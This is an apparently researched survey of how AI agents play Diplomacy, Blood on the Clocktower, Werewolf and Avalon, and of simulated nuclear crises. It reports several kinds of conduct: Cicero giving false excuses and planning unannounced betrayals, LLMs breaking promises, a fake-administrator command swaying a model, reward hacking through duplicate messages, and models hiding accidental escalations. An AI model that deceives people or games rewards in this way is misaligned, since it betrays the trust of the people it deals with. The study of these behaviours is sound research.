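On a normal turn, players first talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across the sea. One unit attacking one defender usually fails because equal strength produces a standoff. Support from a second unit, which may belong to another player, breaks the tie. Most conquests therefore need a neighbour's help, but the rules don't require the neighbour to keep a promise. Everyone's side is public, unlike in hidden-role games such as Werewolf, but players can't see what the others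 are about to order.

Most games end without an outright winner. Cicero's games stopped after the game year 1908, and each player's score depended on the square of their number of centres, $C_i$:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

A player with 10 centres facing six rivals with 4 each scores 100/(100 + 96), or 51%. An outright win scores 100%.

A program can in principle become unbeatable at a two-player zero-sum game by practising against itself. In Diplomacy, a program trained this way has trouble working with human allies, as did the Overcooked policies that trained only with each other. An earlier Meta agent trained by self-play was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people. Cicero's planner therefore had to look for strong moves that stayed fairly close to how people play.

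### The human-anchored planning rule

The planner's algorithm, piKL, starts from an imitation model trained on human games. For any position, this model estimates how likely a person would be to give each possible set of orders. If $\tau_i$ is this human policy for player $i$, piKL assumes that the player chooses the policy $\pi_i$ that maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

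The first term is the expected value of the policy, given the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$. The second term penalizes departures from human play. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two policies match and grows as they differ more. $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one order to another can't help. This means that $Q_i(a) - \lambda \log(\pi_i(a)/\tau_i(a))$ must be the same for every order $a$, where $Q_i(a)$ is the order's expected value. Solving for the policy gives

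$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}.$$

An order is likely if people often choose it, if it is valuable, or both. Suppose people choose a familiar order 80% of the time and a better one 20% of the time, and the two have values of 0 and 1:

| | Human probability | Value | Probability at λ = 1 | Probability at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar order | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
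| Better order | 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the better order has weight $0.2e \approx 0.54$ and the familiar one has weight 0.8, so the better order has a probability of 0.40. At $\lambda = 0.2$, its weight rises to $0.2e^5 \approx 29.7$ and its probability to 0.97, so habit has little effect.

Each player's best policy depends on everyone else's, so piKL repeats the calculation many times. In each round, it computes every player's policy against the other players' average policies from earlier rounds. These averages converge to an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included.

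Cicero used a much weaker anchor for its own orders. After predicting the other players, it chose the order with the highest value of $u_i + \lambda \log \tau_i$, with $\lambda = 0.003$. In the example, people's four-to-one preference for the familiar order would give that order an advantage of only $0.003 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.004$, so Cicero would choose the better order even if its value were 0.005 instead of 1.

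### From forecast to message

The imitation model takes both the conversation and the board as input, so a message can change the predicted moves. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which Cicero, as France, is fighting England and has just offered a truce. If England agrees, the planner estimates an 85% chance that the English fleet will leave the Channel, and Cicero starts to pull back. If England's reply is hostile, the planner estimates about a 90% chance of an English attack, and Cicero attacks Edinburgh while keeping its armies on the coast. In a third version, England agrees on condition that Cicero moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. The planner rates moving the armies as too dangerous, so Cicero withdraws its fleet but leaves the armies in place.

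Cicero then turns the plan into an intent, which lists orders for both Cicero and the player it is writing to. Cicero's orders are the ones it currently plans to give this turn. For the recipient, the planner picks the orders that would help Cicero most from those the recipient seems likely to give.

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes a message that fits the intent. It learned from nearly 13 million messages in 40,408 human games. To teach it how messages relate to orders, the researchers used another model to label each message with the orders it implied. They trained that second model only on exchanges that appeared truthful.

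Finally, several filters check the message. A group of 16 classifiers detects nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removes messages that contradict the intent, and detects 65% of them. A third estimates how each message would affect the other players' moves and blocks messages that would hurt Cicero, such as an honest warning to a neighbour it is about to attack.

Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message. When time runs out, it plays its latest plan.

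### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five games.

Comparing Cicero's score with its opponents' average of 12.4% slightly overstates its performance, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100% and anything Cicero gained lowered that average. Its score was still strong, at 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

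Cicero's opponents didn't know they were playing a program. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in the article's supplement that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and feared that people would treat a known program differently. In an earlier experiment without dialogue, some players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. The team told everyone after the games were over.

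### How much the talking helped

The league result doesn't show how much planning and dialogue each contributed, because no silent version of Cicero took part. In USC ICT's *Meta's algorithm tackles both language and strategy in a classic board game*, the researcher Jonathan Gratch questions how much the dialogue helped. He notes that experts judged about 10% of messages inconsistent with the plan or the board, and concludes that "it's saying a lot of crap". But the experts rated messages before filtering, so players probably saw fewer mistakes.

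Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested the question in two ways in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. These copies used ordinary language in a third of the games. In another third, only messages about game actions got through, and in the rest, the copies sent random messages from old human games.

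The best kind of talk gained an estimated 0.2 more centres than random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. So the content of messages between copies made little difference, although a benefit of nearly one centre remains possible. Copies that share a planner may have little information to exchange, so this experiment can't show how much talk helps when playing with people.

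The second experiment consisted of 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The copies won 20 games, but they held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 if they had only been as strong as the people. The number of centres is a clearer sign of strength, and Cicero finished with more centres on average than people did with each of the seven powers, by margins from 0.2 as Italy to 6.9 as Austria.

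To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned orders before each round of talks, and logged Cicero's plans. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient's final orders included it but their original plan did not. The researchers also looked for broken commitments, where a player agreed to a move and then didn't make it.

| Sender and recipient | Successful suggestions | Messages with a broken commitment |
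|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |

People persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them. Cicero still had more centres, so its advantage must have come largely from its moves. But its messages weren't necessarily poor. These players knew a program was taking part and became good at recognising it, so some may have ignored sensible suggestions because Cicero sent them. The same messages could have worked better in the 2022 league, where nobody had this warning.

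### Did Cicero lie?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, also cites the stronger claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Critics say it made promises it never meant to keep and broke alliances when doing so was most useful.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, gives the most detailed examples in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero planned to attack a partner, it usually stopped writing to them. The language model still wrote messages that were honest about the attack, but the filters rejected all of them because sending them would have hurt Cicero's position.

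After making a move that a partner disliked, Cicero often opened the next round by apologising and saying it would have changed its orders if it had seen their message in time. This was false, since it had followed its plan. Zijlstra thinks the model learned the excuse from human games, where people often use it after a silence. Partners frequently believed it and kept cooperating, at least the first time.

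Cicero's design explains how an agent with mostly honest messages could do this. Cicero bases its messages on its planned orders for the current turn, so a promise about that turn normally matches the plan when Cicero sends it, but the plan can change afterwards. A commenter in the forum discussion *Meta AI announces Cicero* gave this as the reason that honest messages don't make a fully honest agent.

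Cicero's planning rule only weakly favored keeping promises. Suppose a promise makes the promised order 99 times as likely as a betrayal in the imitation model. With $\lambda = 0.003$, this gives the promised order an advantage of only $0.003 \times \ln 99 \approx 0.014$. If values are expected shares of the final score, Cicero would break the promise for a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points.

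Cicero's promises about later turns were even less connected to its plans. The intended orders for those turns came from the imitation model instead of the planner, so Cicero could promise help next spring without planning to give it. Its excuses about past turns weren't tied to any plan.

The figures from Wongkamjan and colleagues support Meta's milder claim, because Cicero broke specific commitments less often per message than people did. However, only about half of the cases their detector flagged were genuine. The detector also couldn't identify broken alliances and didn't check for silence or false excuses. People suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for other people's messages, but they were very poor at spotting real lies.

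It is reasonable to describe what Cicero wrote about its current orders as "largely honest", but not to say that it would "never intentionally backstab", because Zijlstra describes attacks that Cicero planned on its partners without telling them.

Agents without a language model could also betray players. Diplodocus, a Meta agent for the version of Diplomacy without communication, played Italy in one game against Zijlstra's Austria. It entered one of his home centres, then repeatedly gave his units support that had no tactical use. He took this as an offer to cooperate and lowered his guard, and it immediately launched a crippling attack.

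### One model for both jobs

Cicero needed a language model built for Diplomacy and a separate planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that lets a general model play the full game without training on it. For each unit, the harness lists every legal order and describes the neighbouring regions, the nearest enemies and the nearest centres to capture. The model exchanges messages, keeps a private diary, rates each rival on a scale from enemy to ally, and writes its own orders.

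In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Games ended by 1925. The score is the number of years survived plus the number of centres, with a bonus for winning early. Based on the reported scores, the years appear to count from 1900, so a model that reaches 1925 with 14 centres would score 25 + 14 = 39.

OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points, just ahead of Kimi-K2 with 40.6. Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4. Without the 25 points for survival, o3's score equals about 16 centres and Gemma's about 4, only one more than France has at the start. The best models could therefore turn a plan into conquests, at least against weak opponents. But between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid even though the prompt listed the legal ones, a problem that Cicero's planner would have prevented.

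Much of the remaining weakness was excessive caution. With the first version of the prompt, Mistral Small held its units in place 58.9% of the time. A much more forceful version, which included the statement that holding never wins, reduced this to 24.1%. With the same change, Devstral Small went from winning 3 of 10 games as France to winning 9 of 10 (p ≈ 0.02). Some of the strategy therefore came from the people who wrote the prompts, as in the StarCraft experiments with expert prompts.

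The models also broke many promises. Another language model judged the messages and orders from eight games per model, and the share of promises it counted as broken ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. All four models in this test kept most promises to stay neutral but broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit. Some of these broken support promises were probably mistakes, because general models often write invalid support orders and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The rates can't be compared with Cicero's, which are shares of all messages.

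In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had one round of talks to improve its relations with the other powers, all of which opposed it. Appeals to reason or fairness rarely worked, while lies and apologies did better. A command from a fake administrator worked about as often as the most successful of these and shifted allegiances more than twice as far, a weakness few human players would have. The recipients were all copies of Mistral Small, so other models may be harder to fool.

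Duffy and colleagues also compared o3 and Kimi-K2 with and without messages, and o3 led by 0.65 points with them (p = 0.79) and by 3.1 points without them (p = 0.021). They suggest that o3's good relations made it reluctant to take territory from allies. That would fit the TextCraft games, in which the strongest pair of models did worse when they could chat. But the p-values imply that the two leads differ by less than one standard error, so messages may not have affected o3's lead.

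### Training a language model to choose orders

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a language model to do the work of Cicero's planner in the version without talk. The main obstacle is the number of combinations. A unit has about 26 possible orders, so a player with ten units has roughly $26^{10}$, or 140 trillion, ways to move. DipLLM chooses for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already given:

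$$\pi(a^1, \dots, a^D \mid s) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} \pi(a^d \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^{d-1})$$

Here $s$ is the board, $D$ the number of units and $a^d$ the order for unit $d$. Ten units now require ten choices from about 26 orders each, and the model can still coordinate an attack with its support because each choice is conditioned on the earlier ones.

The training data came from games played by DipNet, a small network that imitates people. A version of piKL estimated the value of each set of orders, and training made the valuable ones more likely. Its probability for an order is proportional to $\tau(a)^\beta e^{Q(a)}$. This matches Cicero's rule when $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, but value has less effect on the probabilities when both are lower. When both are 0.2, the better order in the earlier example gets a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.97 under Cicero's rule.

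Against a mixed group of opponents, DipLLM averaged a score of 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, with neither using search during the game. Against six copies of Cicero that did use search, DipLLM still won more than the 14.3% of games expected of an equal player, and took 10% to 20% as long per turn as they did. Xu and colleagues say DipLLM needed 1.5% of Cicero's training data, although they estimated Cicero's amount from its use of computing hardware.

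The ablation shows where this strength came from. Each version played against six copies of DipNet:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| All orders at once, no training | 0.2% |
| All orders at once, with training | 0.8% |
| One unit at a time, no training | 9.9% |
| One unit at a time, with training | 29.4% |

Choosing orders for one unit at a time made the game manageable, but before fine-tuning, the model still scored less than an equal share against a fairly weak opponent. It became strong only after fine-tuning on examples that a search algorithm had evaluated. DipLLM shows that a language model can learn much of a planner's skill and then play without running the search.

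In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to train planning and talking together. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B on the full game, at a cost of about $30,000. The model earned a point for each centre it gained, lost one for each centre it lost, and received smaller rewards for other things, including 0.02 for each message during movement phases.

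One of the two large training runs improved and the other levelled off, apparently because the model never learned to use the tool that ends a phase. In the successful run, the small reward for each message taught the model to write more, but not necessarily to negotiate better. It began to send duplicate messages, which earned the reward without adding anything to the negotiation, and to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward.

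The researchers then added descriptions of ten behaviours from the successful run, such as building coalitions and trading favours, to the prompt of an untrained copy playing France. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They report p = 0.006 for ten games with these descriptions and ten without, but their test statistic matches 20 games in each group. With ten in each, the p-value would be about 0.06, so the benefit is less certain than reported.

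### Whether general models now plan as well as talk

A general language model can now negotiate with six rivals and write orders for every unit in the same game of Diplomacy, which in 2022 required a specially trained dialogue model and a search algorithm. The better models can also conquer a large part of the board from weak opponents.

The evidence that general models plan well is much weaker. The main results for models without special training come from games against Devstral Small, and small changes to the prompt had large effects. DipLLM beat Cicero's planner, but only after special training and in games without communication between players. Yan and colleagues trained a model on the full game but didn't test it against Cicero or people. The general models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may plan considerably better.

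Cicero's code is public, so researchers could have it play in the same full games as current models and people. Playing some of those games without messages would show whether a model can win through its orders alone or needs its messages to make up for weak orders.

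## Secret teams in Blood on the Clocktower, Werewolf and Avalon

In Blood on the Clocktower, Werewolf and Avalon, a few players form a secret team and know who their teammates are, while the rest have to work out who belongs to it. Language models now play well enough to plan a teammate's sacrifice in private and carry it out in public.

In the Clocktower tests, GPT-6 Astra is rated far higher than the best model from seven months earlier. The ratings measure whole teams, though, so a high rating could come from good lying, good detective work or easy cooperation between copies of the same model.

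### What the secret is worth

In Werewolf, the werewolves secretly choose a villager to kill each night. By day, all surviving players talk, then vote to execute someone. The villagers win by executing every werewolf, and the werewolves win once the villagers no longer outnumber them. Some villagers have powers. The seer can check one player's side each night, and the doctor can protect one player from the werewolves.

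A short calculation shows how much the werewolves gain from knowing each other. Take seven players, two of them werewolves, and suppose the villagers have no powers and the village executes a random player each day. Four villagers and two werewolves survive the first night, so the first execution hits a werewolf with probability 2/6. If it misses, the werewolves win that night. If it hits, they kill another villager, and the next execution has to find the last werewolf among four players. The village wins with probability

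$$\frac{2}{6} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{12},$$

or about 8%. To do better, the villagers have to pool what they know, and the werewolves hear nearly everything they say. A seer who announces a discovery helps the village and will probably die the next night. The werewolves have all their information from the start, but their lies must agree with each other and with whatever facts come out later.

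Blood on the Clocktower gives every player a character with its own power, so players have more evidence to pool and more ways to corrupt it. The leader of the evil team, the Demon, kills someone each night, and the good team wins by executing the Demon. Players can also talk to each other in private.

### 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower

In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcast host Patel (2026) describes 386 ranked games in which copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team. He spent about $20,000 on model use, or about $52 per ranked game. Blanco (2026) reports in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* that the project's website has 538 games to replay, with every player's reasoning. If the $20,000 covered all 538, each game cost about $37.

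GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. Its rating is about 430 Elo points above that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By the Elo formula, its expected score against Opus 4.6 is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-430/400}} \approx 0.92,$$

so Astra should win about 92% of their games. Blanco adds that GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model from March, is 580 points below Astra, which gives Astra an expected score of 97%. The two gaps together put GPT-5.4 about 150 points below Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 should win about 70% of games between those two. OpenAI's models therefore went from clearly behind to far ahead in six months.

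These percentages are predictions from the ratings and may differ from the models' head-to-head results. The tournament was a round robin with extra rounds for the newest models, and 386 games leave few for each pairing. Ten models, for example, would form 45 pairings, with fewer than nine games each on average. Most of the evidence about how Astra and Opus 4.6 compare must therefore come from their games against other models, though a gap of 430 points is far too large to dismiss as a quirk of the ratings.

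### The Demon and the expendable minion

Patel describes one game in detail. Astra controlled the evil players and Claude Opus 5.5 the good ones. Harper, the Demon, claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who gets a clue about who is evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power changes which characters are in the game. The power takes effect at the start, so it doesn't depend on the Baron staying alive.

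In a whisper, Alex, the evil team's Baron, told his teammate Harper to accuse him. "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper," he wrote. The Undertaker is a good character who learns the true character of each executed player. Harper did as Alex suggested, and the good players executed Alex. Later, the real Undertaker announced that Alex had been the Baron and concluded that Harper's information was genuine. Harper became the most trusted player and kept killing good players at night until evil won.

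Harper could have claimed to be the Investigator without any help, but an accused teammate who didn't know the plan might have accused Harper in return. Harper also had to name the right character. If Harper had called Alex the Poisoner, another evil character, the Undertaker's report would have exposed the lie. The whisper dealt with both problems before anyone spoke in public.

The last step needed no cooperation from the evil team because an honest player supplied the proof. Alex mentions the Undertaker only as a possibility in his message, so he seems to have planned for that character without knowing whether it was in the game.

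The Undertaker's mistake was to treat a true accusation as proof of an honest accuser. Suppose the good players start out thinking there is a 25% chance that Harper is evil. A real Investigator learns that one of two players is a particular evil character, so a guess between the two is right half the time. Let $b$ be the probability that an evil player in Harper's position would accuse a real teammate. Once the accusation turns out to be true, the chance that Harper is evil is

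$$\frac{0.25\,b}{0.25\,b + 0.75 \times 0.5}.$$

If evil players rarely do this, say with $b = 0.05$, the chance falls to 3%, and trusting Harper is sensible. If $b = 0.5$, it stays at 25%, and the Undertaker's report gives no information about Harper's honesty. The sacrifice therefore works best against players who don't expect it, and should lose much of its value once opponents have seen it a few times. A model that starts each game with no memory of earlier games can't learn this from experience.

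In another game, Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. One good player, again named Harper, was the Saint, whose execution makes the good team lose immediately. The town had correctly identified Jules as the Demon, but one evil player could become the new Demon if Jules died, and realised that the town would have no way of knowing about the change.

She joined the crowd calling for Jules's execution instead of defending him. She added that if the game didn't end after he died, the town should execute Harper next, because Harper's claim to be the Saint would be the last thing left unexplained. This sounds like careful reasoning, since executing the Demon normally ends the game. Harper, sure that Jules was the Demon, called the proposal a "fair deal". Jules then used his last words to urge the town to hold Harper to it.

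The evil player explained the plan in public, in a form that only her teammates could read correctly. Jules knew she was evil, so he could recognize the plan and support it without talking to her privately.

Patel chose these games because they impressed him, so they can't show how often models play this well. He also finds that the models' long-range strategy and reasoning are still limited. In an earlier experiment with Claude models in the same game, evil players had trouble forming deep plans together even though they knew who their teammates were, and a misreading could spread through the whole group when nobody challenged it. Researchers could use the 538 published games to count how often evil teams deliberately sacrifice a member and to check whether they win more often when they do.

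### What a team's rating mixes together

Each model has a single rating that combines its results on the good and evil teams. Blanco reports that OpenAI's advantage comes from the good side, where its models are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. On the evil side, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are nearly level. The winner therefore seems to lead mainly because it is hard to fool, even though the benchmark's title is about lying.

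Researchers can separate the two sides by giving each model two ratings. If $p$ is the probability that a good team of model A beats an evil team of model B, a simple version is

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = c + g_A - e_B,$$

where $g_A$ is A's strength as good, $e_B$ is B's strength as evil, and $c$ is the advantage that the rules give the good side. A tournament in which every model plays both sides supplies enough information to estimate all of these. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* takes this approach to Werewolf, with seven models and ten matches for each pair.

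Clocktower Radio, a hobby project separate from Patel's, has pairs of models play mirrored games, so that each takes both sides. An early version of its leaderboard, from May 2026, shows how much one number can hide:

| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 ± 105 | 76% | 74% | 34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 ± 101 | 88% | 58% | 26 |

The two ratings are nearly the same, but MiMo appears to be better at detective work and worse at lying. With so few matches, the difference between the two profiles could still be chance (p ≈ 0.07). The harness removes some other sources of luck. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains that ordinary code replaces the human storyteller who normally runs the game, and it shuffles the order of play in every phase so that no seat has a lasting advantage.

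Even separate ratings don't isolate skill at deception or detection. An evil team of copies may win because each copy lies well, or because copies can easily guess what their teammates will do. Jules's last words are an example, since he and the player who set the trap were the same model. A good team may win because its members see through lies, or because they find each other's arguments convincing. In the survival game ALEM, all six mixed teams coordinated worse than the average of their members' single-model teams, so the benefit of playing with copies could be large.

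Using one model for all the good players and another for all the evil players may also let players tell the teams apart by writing style, without understanding the game. This could help the good team a great deal, since the evil team already knows who is on each side. Nothing in Patel's two stories suggests that this happened, and in both of them the good team trusted the wrong player. A separate program could test for this by rewriting all messages in one style to see whether the good team's win rate falls.

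Mixed teams would test how much Astra's success depends on playing with copies of itself. If it wins nearly as often when its evil teammates are a different model, the copies matter little. Changing the model behind one good player at a time would show how much a single sceptic helps the good team.

### Werewolf in Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, run Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. Game Arena added Werewolf, its first team game, in February 2026. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) presents it as a test of communication, teamwork and deduction from incomplete information, skills that companies also need from AI agents working together on a problem.

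At the launch, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all of Game Arena's rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Those rankings predate GPT-6 Astra and other newer models, so they no longer show which models play best.

The same two models also had the highest Elo ratings in chess, which Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* attributes to strategic reasoning about ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. Because chess has no teammates, secrets or conversation, this overlap is little evidence that Werewolf measures a separate social skill. A model that did much better at one game than the other would be more informative.

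### Choosing between things to say

A language model that talks well may still make poor choices, partly because its choices are predictable. Models tend to favour some options for reasons that come from their training text, not the game. In Werewolf, if the werewolves attack one of the five villagers at random, the doctor has at best a one-in-five chance of protecting the right player. If they attack the first villager on the list 60% of the time, a doctor who notices can protect the right player 60% of the time.

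In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, a language model first reasons about which side each player is probably on. It then writes several different candidate actions, which may be statements to make in the discussion or choices of whom to attack or vote against. A policy trained by reinforcement learning picks one.

Suppose the seer accuses a werewolf. The model might propose denying the accusation, claiming to be the real seer, or accusing a third player. If the model made the choice, it might nearly always deny. The policy can learn from many games how often each response leads to a win, and can vary its choice so that a denial doesn't give a werewolf away.

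The candidates also make training manageable, because the policy can learn to compare a handful of sentences instead of having to try every possible one. Cicero worked in the opposite order, choosing its moves first and then writing messages to fit them. In Werewolf, the statement is often the most important move, so it makes sense to generate the possible statements before choosing.

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) tested an agent trained with reinforcement learning against four others in a round robin. Three of the others, ReAct, ReCon and Concurrent, had a language model write their actions directly. Each pair of agents played 100 games with five copies of one as the villagers and two copies of the other as the werewolves, and 100 more with the sides reversed. The trained agent had the highest win rate as the villagers against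 every opponent, and also did best as the werewolves.

The fourth, Atomic, is the most useful comparison because it also combined a language model with a trained policy. The policy chose from a fixed list of prewritten actions, and the model then put the choice into words. The researchers attribute its weaker results to the list, since no list can cover everything a player might want to say. The NetHack player had a similar problem when it needed to drop gold and had no skill for it.

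With 100 games per pairing, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and two such rates need to differ by about 14 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Winning every comparison on both sides is stronger evidence than any single result. But Concurrent was built for a different version of Werewolf, and the agents differ in their prompts and memory as well as in the policy, so the tournament is better evidence for the complete agent than for the policy alone.

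The researchers also compared individual players by placing each among six copies of the trained agent or among six people. This avoids some of the problems with teams of copies, because the other six players stay the same when one player is replaced. The researchers judged that the agent played at a human level.

A policy that only chooses among a language model's suggestions can't make a statement the model never suggests. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game with Iterative Latent Space* (2025) addresses this by also changing the model. It groups possible statements into a limited number of strategies and works out how often a player should use each. It then trains the language model to speak accordingly and repeats the process. The improved model can suggest better statements in the next round, but this requires training a language model for one particular game.

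### Writing strategies for a search algorithm

*Strategist* (2024) improves a written strategy without changing the language model. At the upper level of its method, the model writes and revises strategies as text. At the lower level, tree search uses the strategy to choose what to do by looking ahead through possible moves and replies.

One of its two test games, the Game of Pure Strategy, has no talking or hidden roles. In the usual version, two players each hold cards numbered 1 to 13. Each round reveals a prize card worth 1 to 13 points, and both players bid one card at the same time. The higher bid wins the prize, and both players discard the cards they bid.

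No fixed plan is safe in this game if the opponent knows it. For example, a player might follow the obvious plan of bidding the value of each prize, such as bidding their 9 for the 9. An opponent who expects this can bid one more for every prize from 1 to 12 and use their 1 on the 13, winning the game by 78 points to 13. Predictable choices cause the same problem in Werewolf.

The improvement loop begins with a strategy the model has written, such as a way to estimate how good a position is from the remaining cards and the score. The tree search uses this estimate to compare moves without playing out every possible game. The strategy then plays against others the model has written, and the model reads the results and suggests changes. In this game, it might notice that the strategy wastes high cards on small prizes. The model then writes a new version to play, and the better strategies become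 the starting points for further changes.

This resembles StarSkirmish, in which models revise a StarCraft program after practice games, except that here the search also helps choose moves during play. The search can still find a reply that loses at once if the written strategy doesn't account for it. It uses the written strategy to judge which positions are worth reaching, and would otherwise have to explore far more of the game.

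Avalon is a hidden-role game for five or more players. A leader proposes a team for a quest, and everyone votes openly on the proposal. If it passes, each team member secretly chooses whether to support the quest, and evil members can make it fail. The good side needs three successful quests to win. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil, but the evil side can still win at the end by identifying Merlin. Merlin therefore has to guide the others without seeming to know too much.

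*Strategist* compares its method with human players, agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, other language-model agents, and other ways of having a model improve its own strategy. It reports that the method beat the other programs and was competitive with the human players. The two games suit the method because a program can simulate their bids, votes and quests exactly. A program can simulate how a sentence will change what four other players believe much less accurately, so the search helps less with talking than with voting. For the discussion, the method improves a written guide that prompts the model to consider certain questions before it speaks.

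In the games with people, *Strategist* found that its agent varied its actions more than the human players did, which made its identity harder to deduce. The benefit is easy to see for Merlin. In a game with three good and two evil players, the evil players start with a one-in-three chance of guessing Merlin correctly. Suppose Merlin votes against 90% of the teams that include an evil player, and the other good players vote against half of them. If someone has voted against three such teams, the chance that this player is Merlin, going by their votes alone, is

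$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 2 \times 0.5^3} \approx 0.74.$$

If Merlin votes against only 60% of these teams, the chance falls to 0.46. But Merlin then supports the other 40%, which evil players could sabotage, and gives the other good players much less information. Unpredictable voting protects a player from enemies but also hides useful information from allies, so the right amount of randomness depends on how closely each side is watching the votes.

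## Signalling and escalation in simulated nuclear crises

Each side in a nuclear crisis knows its enemy and lies mostly about what it will do next, unlike players in Avalon and Blood on the Clocktower, who lie about who they are. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put language models in charge of two fictional nuclear powers and recorded each model's announcements, predictions about its opponent and actions. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side launched a nuclear strike or threatened to destroy cities.

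Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, that all five models they tested escalated in simulated conflicts, though rarely to nuclear weapons. It is still unclear why models escalate.

### One turn

The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 329 turns. One country, Alpha, has 1,944 warheads and a small army under a cautious, image-conscious president. The other, Beta, has 347 warheads and a huge army under an unpredictable premier.

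Each turn has three phases, which both models complete without seeing the other's choices. In the first, a model judges whether its opponent's actions have matched its statements and how well each side reads the other. In the second, it forecasts the opponent's next action. In the third, it announces an intention, called the signal, and chooses an action, which may differ from the signal. It must also explain how the action fits the forecast. Ordinary code then works out the result.

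The signal differs from a promise in Diplomacy, where players talk before they write their orders. Payne's appendix describes signals in one passage as communication within the turn, but in another as visible to the opponent only on the next turn, beside the action they were about. If the second description is right, a false signal can't mislead the opponent about the current turn. It can only build or damage a reputation, although a conditional threat may still affect later turns.

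### A ladder with uneven steps

The models choose from 30 actions, an updated version of the "escalation ladder" that the strategist Herman Kahn described in 1965. They see only descriptions, but each action has a hidden number:

| Action | Value |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return all forces to their starting positions | 0 |
| All-out conventional war | 100 |
| Limited nuclear strike on a military target | 450 |
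| Threat to destroy major cities | 850 |
| Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 1000 |

The side whose action has the higher value gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of 5 points wins outright. A diplomatic protest has a value of 3, all-out conventional war 100, and a single nuclear strike 450. In the game between two copies of Claude, one trailed by 3.95 points on turn 5 and won on turn 7, when it threatened cities and the other threatened only military forces.

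Nuclear fighting also wears down both armies, and the game ends in mutual destruction if both sides choose 1000 at the same time. But the score doesn't include civilian deaths. Threats against cities count as only 350 until someone has used a nuclear weapon, so the first strike makes every later threat more valuable.

An action at 125 or above on the escalation ladder has a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally rising one to three rungs. Only the side that made the move learns that the increase was unintended. There were 46 such accidents, and no model told its opponent about any of them.

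### Words, forecasts and weapons

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Average forecast error | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Games in which it reached 450 | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached 850 | 64% | 36% | 29% |
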